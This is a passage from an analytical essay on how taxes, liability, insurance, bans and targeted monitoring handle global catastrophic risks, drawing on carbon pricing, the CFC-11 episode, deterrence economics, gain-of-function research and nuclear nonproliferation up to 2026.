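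Even if the average is right, carbon pricing has had only a small effect on world emissions so far. If every existing scheme reduced the emissions it covers by 6.8 per cent, world emissions would be about 2 per cent lower than without it. Higher prices and wider coverage should achieve more, but fewer than ten studies cover schemes with average prices above $30, so estimates of what a really high carbon price would do are still largely extrapolation.

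### Collecting the tax from a few thousand firms

A government can tax billions of small acts without billing each person responsible. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, whoever burns it, so the government can tax the refinery for the carbon in its petrol. The refinery then raises its price, which gives drivers a reason to drive less or buy a more efficient car.

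Economists call this *upstream* collection. Metcalf and Weisbach calculate that in the United States, a country of some 340 million people, a well-designed tax could cover about 80 per cent of emissions by collecting from only a few thousand taxpayers. It could cover almost 90 per cent at a modest additional cost.

The number of people who cause a harm can therefore be far larger than the number of places where a government has to control it. A refinery is close to being a *chokepoint*, a scarce material, service or facility that every route to a harm must pass through. A tax is harder to collect where there is no chokepoint, as with deforestation, because people can clear a forest and release its carbon without going through a refinery or importer.

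### CFCs and the factories that kept making them

Governments used the same principle against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), but with a ban instead of a tax. These gases damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Huge numbers of people owned refrigerators and spray cans that contained CFCs, but only chemical plants produced the gases. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 therefore required countries to phase out production by 2010 (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*). Consumers only had to buy the replacement products. Bostrom cites the Protocol as a case in which states solved a global problem.

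In 2018, however, scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had unexpectedly risen. According to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*, the increase began in 2012 and probably came from illegal production for insulation foam. CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere and stays there for decades, so scientists could tell from air samples, without inspecting factories, that somebody was still emitting it.

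They then had to work out where the emissions came from. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma frequently measure the gas. Its concentration rises when the wind blows from a region with large emissions, and researchers can use a computer model of air movements to estimate how much that region emits. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used this method to track emissions after the discovery.

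According to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, scientists attributed roughly half of the increase to illegal production in eastern China, and the Chinese government responded with a crackdown. Emissions have since returned to their previous levels, according to Meteorological Technology International's *NASA-funded network tracks the rise and fall of ozone pollutants*.

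The illegal production went on for about six years before scientists raised the alarm, which was bad but not disastrous. In Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China*, Matthew Rigby, the lead author of the 2019 study, said the increase was too small to undo the ozone layer's recent recovery. If it had persisted, it could have delayed full recovery, which scientists expect around the middle of the century. He compared its climate effect to about 35 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly a tenth of the United Kingdom's greenhouse gas emissions.

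The measurements identified only a region, so someone on the ground still had to find the factories and close them. This last step was *targeted monitoring*, in which the authorities watch particular people, materials, purchases or facilities. But it could begin years after the offence and still prevent most of the harm.

### Voters, low prices and sudden damage

A carbon tax affects almost everyone, so almost every voter may have a reason to dislike it. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014. ANU Reporter's *World’s largest study shows carbon pricing reduces emissions* notes that Australian emissions from fossil fuels fell while the price was in force, then rose again, although other changes in the economy could explain some of this. Canada abolished its federal fuel charge in April 2025. This was the main reason worldwide carbon tax revenue fell 20 per cent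 that year, to $27 billion, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

Revenue from trading systems rose 13 per cent over the same period, to more than $80 billion. Perhaps voters object less to permits because industrial firms buy them and no charge appears on a household's fuel bill. Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* reports that new schemes have also started in India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam. Political resistance has evidently not stopped carbon pricing from spreading, but it may help explain why prices are so low.

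Estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide vary widely, but Ritchie and Rosado put the typical median above $100, about five times the average carbon price. They calculate that a carbon price of $10 a tonne adds about 2 per cent to the cost of petrol, too little for drivers to notice from one month to the next. A price of $100 would add about 15 per cent. The long-run responses found in the fuel-price studies imply that people would then buy roughly 5 to 13 per cent less petrol, so most driving would continue even at a price close to the estimated damage. By Pigou's standard, this would be acceptable if the remaining journeys were worth more than the harm they caused. A government that wants to bring emissions close to zero would also need other policies, such as support for cleaner technologies that make it cheaper to switch, and the tax has no effect in countries that decline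 to levy it.

The case for charging people afterwards also assumes that damage increases gradually. Bostrom describes a possible climate in which greenhouse gases accumulate for a long time with little visible effect, and then temperatures rise sharply. He also imagines a world where CFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases and also damage ozone, were useful to industry on a much larger scale and affected the climate only after a long delay. In either case, the gases would already be in the air by the time people saw the damage, and a tax imposed then could not remove them.

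A threshold also makes it hard to choose the rate. In the thought experiment about X per cent of income, one more person taking the action does no harm until half the world has taken it, and then one more causes a catastrophe. The usual rule of charging for marginal harm is therefore little help. The government has to choose a safe total and estimate what price will achieve it, and it could easily get the estimate wrong. Suppose that avoiding a tipping point required a 10 per cent cut in emissions. After correction for publication bias, the carbon prices in the 2024 meta-analysis reduced emissions by between 4 and 15 per cent, depending on the scheme, so only some would have been enough. A cap on the number of permits gives more control over the total, provided that firms comply.

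Finally, a tax requires some way to measure what people do. Petrol use is easy to measure because refineries keep records of what they sell. If people could do the same harm with something they made unseen at home, the tax office would have no record on which to base a tax. Bostrom accepts that cumulative threats might require closer surveillance if the harmful conduct were very hard to observe.

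Surveillance and stronger social control could also be important in another of his examples, the "runaway mob", which kills everyone it meets who refuses to join and grows as frightened people join it. This too is a cumulative threat, because each new member adds only a little to the mob's strength. Even if people could see the mob, a tax on membership would be useless, since no ordinary penalty is worse than being killed for refusing. Delay is also far more dangerous than it is with carbon emissions. The police might be able to break up a mob of fifty, but they may be too weak to stop it once it has grown to fifty thousand.

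## Why does a tax fail when one person is enough?

A price or penalty deters someone only if it outweighs what they expect to gain. It is unlikely to deter people in the apocalyptic residual, who would act even if they lost a great deal by it. If one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk of deliberate attack depends almost entirely on those few people, and deterring everyone else barely reduces it.

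A penalty that deterred 990 out of a thousand would-be attackers would be a great success by the usual standards of criminal justice, but any one of the other ten could still start a pandemic.

### Becker's model of deterrence

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out the model that economists still use to analyse penalties. A person commits an offence if they expect to get more out of it than they could by spending their time and resources on something else. Let Y be the gain from the offence, including any psychological satisfaction, f the punishment converted into money, and p the probability of conviction. The expected utility of the offence is

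p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much the person values each outcome. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − pf. If a fraud brings in $10,000 and the courts convict one fraudster in five, any fine above $50,000 makes the fraud a losing bet. Criminals in this model need no unusual motives. They differ from other people in their costs and benefits.

Police, courts and prisons are expensive, so Becker asks how many offences a society should permit. His answer is the number that minimises the total cost of offences, catching offenders and punishing them. Some burglary will usually remain, because preventing the last few burglaries would cost more than the harm they cause. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those extremely harshly. The expected punishment, pf, stays the same, and the government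 spends less on police.

This would be terrible advice for a single-actor threat, because the p in the model is the probability of conviction, and a conviction comes after the offender has done the damage. A society can tolerate that delay with fraud, since it survives each fraud and the penalty discourages the next one.

Penalties also have a ceiling, because a state can take someone's money, freedom and perhaps life, but nothing more. If F is the worst penalty available, deterrence requires pF to be greater than Y, so a person whose Y is greater than F cannot be deterred even if conviction is certain. Becker's model allows for such people because Y includes psychological satisfaction. An attacker who expects to die has already accepted something close to F. One who expects the attack to destroy the government may think a trial unlikely, so p could be lowest for the worst crimes.

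The threat of punishment could deter many of the extortionists in Bostrom's easy-nukes story, who want money and presumably want to be alive and free to spend it. It could also deter some of the merely curious. The remaining group would be smaller, but made up mainly of the people whom threats affect least.

### Punishment and denial

Strategists distinguish *deterrence by punishment*, which threatens to make someone suffer for an act, from *deterrence by denial*, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. For example, prison sentences deter bank robbery by punishment, while vaults deter it by denial.

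We can add denial to the simple version of Becker's model. If s is the probability that an attempt succeeds, the expected gain is roughly

s × Y − p × f

A person who is ready to die may ignore f, but they probably still care about s, because they want the attack to work. A good enough safeguard may therefore deter them. If they try anyway, the safeguard will probably stop them, which a threat of punishment can't do.

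Like interception by the police, a safeguard has to be very reliable if many people are likely to try, and it must be in place before the first attempt. Becker points out that prison prevents some crime because inmates can't commit offences outside. This form of denial works against a burglar who would otherwise commit fifty more burglaries, but it comes too late to prevent a first offence that kills millions.

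### People and companies that cannot pay

Even someone who cares only about money may have too little of it for a penalty to work. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident that does $100,000 of damage. A court can order them to pay the full amount, but they can lose only $30,000, so they will take no more care than if the damage were $30,000. Lawyers call such a person *judgment-proof*, and companies can be judgment-proof too. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage, because most of the loss would fall on others.

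Suppose a biotechnology company has assets of $1 billion, and its work has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that does $1 trillion of damage. It could halve that chance for $1 million a year. The precaution would save the public an average of $50 million a year, fifty times its cost. But the company can't lose more than $1 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected payments by only $50,000 a year. If it cares only about profit, it won't take the precaution.

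That calculation assumes *strict liability*, under which the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a *negligence* rule, where a company that took proper care pays nothing. The precaution would then save this company $100,000 a year instead of $50,000, but it would still cost ten times what it saves.

One possible remedy is to make insurance compulsory. People with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. A legal requirement makes them buy it anyway, but it can also make them more careless, since the insurer now pays for their mistakes. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains that the result depends on whether insurers can observe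 how careful their customers are. If so, they will charge careful customers less, but otherwise the requirement weakens the incentive to take care.

The law could instead require anyone who does dangerous work to have enough assets to pay for an accident. For a pandemic this would amount to a ban, because no company has enough. Shavell also discusses criminal penalties, which can frighten a manager who has no money to lose. Becker's ceiling limits these penalties too, although it is much less of a problem with managers than with people who want to kill.

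### Acting before the harm or after it

Liability makes people pay after they cause harm, while safety regulation requires precautions beforehand. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

A laboratory usually knows its own equipment and staff better than an inspector does, which favours liability. Liability also requires work from the courts only when something goes wrong, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. But no laboratory could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and the victims might never find out which laboratory was responsible. With so much at stake, these two problems seem decisive, and it would be a serious mistake for a government to rely on lawsuits alone.

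Regulators make mistakes too, because they don't fully understand the risks. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* finds that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk to the right level on its own, and that using both is generally best. Regulation can require basic precautions, and liability can give laboratories a reason to take others that the regulator hasn't thought of.

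A tax on the dangerous activity, collected every year whether or not there is an accident, would avoid some of the problems with lawsuits. The company in the example would pay $100 million a year, one ten-thousandth of $1 trillion, or stop the work. Shavell (2011) notes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that a tax reaches people who would escape a lawsuit but requires the state to estimate the expected harm. In his model, the best policy is full liability, with a tax to make up for cases in which nobody would sue.

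A tax or safety rule has little effect on someone working in secret, who will not declare the activity or follow the rule. The authorities would have to find that person or keep them from getting what they need.

### Prices and quantities

A tax sets a price and lets people decide how much of the taxed activity to do. A government can also set the quantity directly, with a quota or a ban. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) showed that if officials knew all the costs and benefits, either method would work equally well, because they could work out the price that leads to the quantity they want. The choice matters when they are unsure, because setting a price leaves them uncertain how much people will do, while setting a quantity leaves them uncertain how much it will cost.

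Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that requires a certain number of flights. The government could offer a price per flight, and the airlines that could spare aircraft most cheaply would accept. This would be efficient, but if the price were slightly too low, too few planes would fly and people would die. Ordering each airline to send a fixed number of planes would be a much better plan, even though it would waste some money.

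The general rule, which Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, restates, compares two slopes. One is how steeply the marginal benefit changes, which in pollution control is the value of preventing one more unit of harm. The other is how steeply the marginal cost of prevention changes. A price is better if the benefit slope is smaller, and a quantity is better if it is larger. In the simplest case, both are straight lines and officials are unsure only about costs. The expected loss from uncertainty is then related as follows:

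loss with a price = loss with a quantity × (benefit slope / cost slope)²

Setting a price loses a hundredth as much as setting a quantity if the benefit slope is a tenth of the cost slope, and a hundred times as much if the benefit slope is ten times the cost slope. Carbon dioxide is closer to the first case over a single year, because one year's emissions add little to what is already in the air. A pathogen that can start a pandemic from a single release is an extreme version of the second case, because the first release does nearly all of the damage, so the right number of releases is zero.

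This argument applies to releases, but not necessarily to the research that might lead to one. If each experiment has a one in a million chance of causing a pandemic, a hundred experiments are almost a hundred times as dangerous as one. The marginal damage is nearly constant, so by Weitzman's rule a price on experiments could work well if the people who run them respond to prices. A government could therefore tax a risky kind of experiment and forbid any release without contradiction.

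The tax would require estimating how dangerous each experiment is, which may be hard. Weitzman mentions a similar difficulty with open-pit mines, where it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but fairly easy to check whether a mine has installed the right equipment. Inspecting a laboratory's containment equipment may likewise be more practical than putting a price on its risk.

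Weitzman's analysis explains why a government should aim for no releases at all, but not how it can achieve that. The producers in his model obey whatever limit the government sets, whereas some people commit mass murder even though every country prohibits it.

### Suppliers have more to lose than attackers

Prices and penalties look more useful for influencing the people an attacker depends on. Laboratories, companies that make DNA to order and software developers generally want to stay in business. Shavell discusses *vicarious liability*, which makes one party pay for harm done by another, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. It reduces risk if the party that pays has assets and some control over the party that does the harm. A DNA company liable for its customers' crimes would have a reason to refuse suspicious orders.

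The company would still be judgment-proof against a catastrophe, so it might spend too little on checking customers. A fine for each order it failed to check would be more effective, because the company could afford to pay it. Inspectors could also impose the fine without waiting for a rare disaster, even if the customer turned out to be harmless.

Higher prices can also reduce the number of capable actors. If equipment becomes too expensive for most people, some who would have misused it will be unable to, even if they don't fear punishment. This helps most when there are already few capable actors. In the earlier table of interception rates, cutting the number of capable actors from 10,000 to 1,000 removes the need to intercept anyone, but cutting it from a billion to 100 million would still leave 10,000 attempts in a century. A high price is also less of an obstacle to a rich organisation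 than to a lone individual.

Bostrom suggests that governments could go further with DNA synthesis by leaving the work to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Most people then could not get a machine at any price, and the companies that had them would have a lot to lose. Tax revenue can also pay for protection, such as vaccine research, which helps whether a pandemic starts with an attack, an accident or an animal.

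### Should dangerous research carry insurance?

The most developed proposal of this kind concerns *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. In October 2014 the United States government paused funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It then commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits. The firm made tentative numerical estimates of the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

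*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed a way to avoid weighing a project's risks and benefits directly. An independent assessor would estimate the expected damage from each dangerous project and add it to the project's cost. For example, a funding body would have to find $4 million for a $1 million project with an expected damage of $3 million. It would do so only if the project looked better than anything else it could support for $4 million. Scientists would still judge the science, but the public would no longer subsidise risky projects by bearing their risks for free. The government would increase funding for the life sciences to cover the extra cost, so that research as a whole did not suffer.

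In one version, the law would make laboratories strictly liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance. Insurers would have a reason to estimate the risk accurately, because they would lose money if they underestimated it and customers if they overestimated it. Laboratories could lower their premiums by finding safer methods. Many universities now insure themselves, which is sensible for small accidents but not for one that could cost more than everything the university owns.

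One objection is that no insurer could pay for a pandemic either. Pielke, in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, asked a couple of leaders in the reinsurance industry, which insures insurers, whether they could insure this research. They said they could, except for losses large enough to threaten their companies' survival. Pielke cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost $16 trillion, about 25 times the reinsurance industry's total capital of $638 billion in 2022.

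Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore accept a cap on liability, but argue that a high cap would still make laboratories more careful. This is plausible, because many precautions against a small leak also prevent a large one. But if the cap were $100 billion, insurers would pay less than 1 per cent of the cost of another Covid-19. Premiums also wouldn't reflect damage above the cap, so two projects with the same chance of an accident would cost the same to insure, even if one could do $1 trillion of damage and the other $100 trillion.

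Deliberate misuse is harder still to insure against. If someone used published research to make a weapon, it might be impossible to show which project had helped them. In the other version of the proposal, a public body would estimate the risk and charge the laboratory in advance, perhaps paying the money to the health and disaster agencies that would respond to a pandemic. No one would need to win a lawsuit, so the charge could cover misuse as well as accidents. This is a considerable advantage, since Gryphon Scientific concluded that misuse was at least as great a risk as accidents. However, Gryphon gave no absolute estimate of the risk of misuse. A public body would also be under more political pressure than an insurer and would lose no money if its estimate was wrong.

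Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't choose between the two versions. They warn that either could do harm if it gave laboratories a reason to hide accidents and near misses, because other laboratories learn from reports of them.

### Accidents, malice and the same fee

Insurance and charges are most promising against accidents, because most people who cause accidents respond to ordinary incentives. Conscience alone may not make them careful enough. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing a podcast interview with Cotton-Barratt, observes that a researcher who accidentally killed five people would feel terrible, but nobody could feel 100 million times worse about killing 500 million. An insurance premium can rise with the expected damage, up to the cap.

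A fee affects accidents and attacks differently. Suppose 10,000 people use a dangerous technique for legitimate work, and each has a one in ten million chance per year of accidentally causing a catastrophe. Ten others want to use it to kill, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of succeeding. The government then charges $1,000 per use. A laboratory that uses the technique 200 times a year now owes $200,000, and half of the legitimate users give it up. An attacker who needs it only a few times, for a single attack, owes a few thousand dollars. One of the ten can't afford this, and the other nine pay.

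| | Before the fee | After the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected accidental catastrophes in a century | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Malicious users | 10 | 9 |
| Expected deliberate catastrophes in a century | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 18 per cent | 13 per cent |

The fee halves the use of the technique and the risk of an accident, but it reduces the risk of an attack by only a tenth. If attacks made up half of the original risk, the expected number of catastrophes falls by 30 per cent. If they made up nine-tenths, it falls by only 14 per cent.

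These numbers are based on the assumption that the people who give up the technique are as careless as those who continue. A flat fee drives out the users who value the technique least, and they may be the careful ones. It also gives the others no reason to be more careful. A premium that depended on safety would work better. If it led the 5,000 users who remained to halve their own chance of an accident, accident risk would be down by three-quarters, and the nine malicious users would account for nearly four-fifths of the remaining danger.

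The fee would help the police a little, because they would have about 5,000 users to check instead of 10,000, but nine of the original ten attackers would still be among those users.

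## What has kept nuclear weapons in few hands?

Penalties and fees rarely stop someone who is determined to kill, so governments have tried to keep nuclear weapons from such people. They could do this because every bomb needs several kilograms of *fissile material*, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, and a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent. Raising that share, called *enrichment*, is difficult because the isotopes are chemically identical and differ in weight by only about 1 per cent. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactor fuel, and a separate plant has to extract it from intensely radioactive waste. Both routes require large buildings, specialised equipment and hundreds of workers, which are expensive and hard to hide.

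The United States spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme. More than four-fifths of this went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the fissile material. About 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

### Material was scarcer than knowledge

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing whether secrecy about design was also a serious barrier. In this "Nth Country Experiment", a few physicists with recent doctorates tried to design a bomb using only unclassified publications. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, reports that they produced a credible design in about three years. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the result as an official finding that bomb design had essentially no secrets left.

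This somewhat overstates how easy the task was. The physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, could use the laboratory's computers, and did not have to build anything. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, thought that practical understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. But plutonium was the main expense in the experiment's cost estimates. The plants to produce it would have cost about $60 million, perhaps $600 million in today's money, and employed several hundred people.

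Many governments could afford to build plants that make fissile material, but a terrorist group almost certainly could not build them unnoticed. A group that stole the material would not need the plants. The physicist Robert Selden said that a terrorist group could build a bomb if it had great technical skill and a lot of resources. The need for fissile material therefore limits who can build a bomb only if governments guard existing material as well as the plants that could make more.

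### Counting kilograms

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Parties without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. All parties may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

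The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the first of these promises through *safeguards*. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site. They also review the design of each plant, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal undeclared work.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in *significant quantities*. One significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. It allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing. Safeguards have to detect a loss before anyone can finish a bomb, whereas a carbon tax audit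 can come years late.

Inspectors cannot always detect missing nuclear material from accounts alone. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could be as large as 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors would also need cameras and seals to be confident that nobody had removed any plutonium.

Safeguards are targeted monitoring of materials and places, so the IAEA does not need to track people's motives or knowledge. It monitors roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations, a far smaller task than monitoring everyone who could understand a bomb design.

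Export controls also make it harder to get the equipment and materials needed to build nuclear weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of equipment and materials that they will sell only under certain conditions.

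Governments have also reduced the amount of material that anyone could steal. Since 1978 the United States has helped research reactors worldwide switch from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium, and more than a hundred have switched or closed. In 1994 it flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads and sold it as reactor fuel.

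Even so, more than a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium remain, enough for tens of thousands of bombs. Most of it belongs to the military programmes of nuclear-armed states, where the IAEA does not inspect. Police have occasionally seized stolen material, including 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague in 1994. No known seizure has come close to a significant quantity, although we cannot know what smugglers have moved undetected.

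### The record since 1963

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Several others gave up weapons or stopped trying to get them.

| State | What it had | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|
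| Sweden | A weapons research programme | By the early 1970s |
| South Korea | An early weapons programme | 1970s, under American pressure |
| Taiwan | A secret weapons programme | 1988, under American pressure |
| Argentina and Brazil | Enrichment plants outside full international inspection | Around 1990 |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | Dismantled them by 1991 |
| Iraq | A secret enrichment programme | 1991, after defeat in the Gulf War |
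| Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Soviet weapons left on their territory | Returned the last of them to Russia by 1996 |
| Libya | Enrichment equipment bought in secret | 2003 |

Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon, although groups such as Aum Shinrikyo wanted one.

The system has had serious failures. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan with designs for the company's *centrifuges*, the fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes. From the late 1980s he and a network of suppliers sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They had some parts made in countries with weak export controls. The trade continued until October 2003, when Western authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

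Khan's network evaded export controls for more than a decade. But Libya, which had bought centrifuges and a bomb design, still had no bomb material when it abandoned its programme. Enrichment was the hard part even for a government with oil money and illegal suppliers.

Inspectors have also missed secret programmes. Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted the IAEA to its declared sites, but the extent of its undeclared work emerged only after the 1991 war. In response, the IAEA drew up the *Additional Protocol* in 1997, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access in states that accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

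Some forecasts have been too pessimistic. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within a decade was more likely than not. None has happened in 22 years. If the chance had been 50 per cent per decade, there would have been about a one in five chance of seeing no attack in that time, so the record is evidence against the forecast but does not refute it. Governments also secured a good deal of nuclear material in those years, partly because of such warnings.

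### Inspectors shut out of Iran

Iran is now the hardest case for safeguards. IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear facilities almost daily until Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since then the agency has been unable to verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which contains about ten significant quantities of uranium-235.

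A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. None of this proves that Iran has moved material into a weapons programme, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the IAEA's inability to verify the stockpile is a gap in monitoring, not evidence of diversion.

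Bombing exploited the chokepoint by damaging plants that had taken years to build, but it also ended the inspections that showed where the material was. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said on 29 November that inspectors could not return until the IAEA condemned the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. Members of parliament have gone further and registered bills to leave the NPT, though parliament had not passed them by late November, according to Церковный (2026) in *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* ("Iran's parliament is ready to formalise the country's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly").

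The dispute also prevented the NPT's five-yearly review conference from agreeing on a final document in May 2026. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also ended without a final document, and the next is due in 2031. The treaty's obligations remain in force, and no new state acquired a bomb after either of the earlier failures, so the immediate danger comes more from the lack of inspections in Iran than from the lack of a final document.

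### Physics, treaties, guarantees and luck

The record may be partly due to the difficulty of making nuclear weapons, and not only to policy. Bostrom says we were lucky that bombs turned out to be hard to make, and his easy-nukes scenario describes how badly things might have gone if they had been easy. The National Security Archive likewise considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

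Physics explains why no private group has nuclear weapons better than it explains why only nine states do. North Korea built a bomb despite being poor, while Japan is rich, owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium and has no bomb. Germany and the Netherlands have enrichment plants but no nuclear weapons of their own. If we include states that could readily get nuclear weapons, there are clearly more than nine capable actors, and something other than physics is restraining the rest.

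Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the NPT with a central role in preventing proliferation. The treaty gives each member some assurance that its neighbours are not building bombs, and opening every legitimate programme to inspection makes a secret one much easier to notice. This effect is hard to measure because the countries most willing to sign were often those that least wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on legal restrictions. American pressure stopped both South Korea's and Taiwan's weapons programmes, which supports his view.

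That pressure worked partly because both relied on the United States for their defence. The historian Francis Gavin argues that the United States has used alliances, along with threats and sanctions, to discourage friends as well as enemies from getting the bomb. A state that trusts a powerful ally to defend it has less need for its own nuclear weapons.

Weaker security promises may encourage governments to seek nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014. Ukraine had never had full control of those weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it. But other governments may still conclude that nuclear weapons would protect them better than such a promise.

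Luck matters more in explaining why nobody has used the weapons that exist than why so few states have them. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Bostrom cites scholars who believe the world needed a good deal of luck to avoid nuclear war, though others disagree about how close it came.

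The absence of nuclear war so far is compatible with a fairly safe world and with one that has been extremely lucky. The nine nuclear states have had their weapons for a combined total of about 500 years. By the statistical rule that the preprint on space settlements uses, that record lets us be 95 per cent confident only that each state's chance of starting a nuclear war is below about one in 170 per year. At that rate, nine states would have about a half per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century. For a 90 per cent chance, each state's yearly risk of starting one would have to be below about one in 8,500.

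### Why nine states are enough to be dangerous

If each state were equally dangerous, a world with the 20 nuclear powers Kennedy feared would have a little more than twice the risk of a world with nine. Limiting their number helps, but any one of the larger arsenals could still devastate civilisation. Nuclear war is a powerful-actor threat, and the danger depends mainly on whether leaders have a reason to attack.

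Nobody can arrest a nuclear-armed state, so its rivals rely on deterrence by punishment. This requires a *second-strike force*, weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. A simple model shows why survival matters so much. Suppose that a leader in a crisis believes there is a probability q that the other side is about to attack. An enemy first strike would cause damage L, while retaliation after the leader's own first strike would cause damage R. If the leader wants only to minimise expected damage at home, striking first looks better when

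q > R / L

If both sides have secure second-strike forces, R is almost as large as L, and it makes sense to wait unless an attack is nearly certain. If a first strike would prevent nine-tenths of the damage, R / L is only 0.1, and striking first makes sense once a leader thinks the chance of an attack is slightly more than 10 per cent. The other leader can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to fear the other.

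Real leaders care about more than the model includes, but it fits Bostrom's account of the Cold War. Before missile submarines made retaliation hard to prevent, American planners were much more inclined to strike pre-emptively in a crisis. The alternatives to submarines were worse. Keeping bombers constantly in the air was expensive and made accidents more likely, and a very large force of protected missile silos could itself threaten the other side with a disarming strike. In the model, Bostrom's "safe first strike" world is one where R / L is small for both sides.

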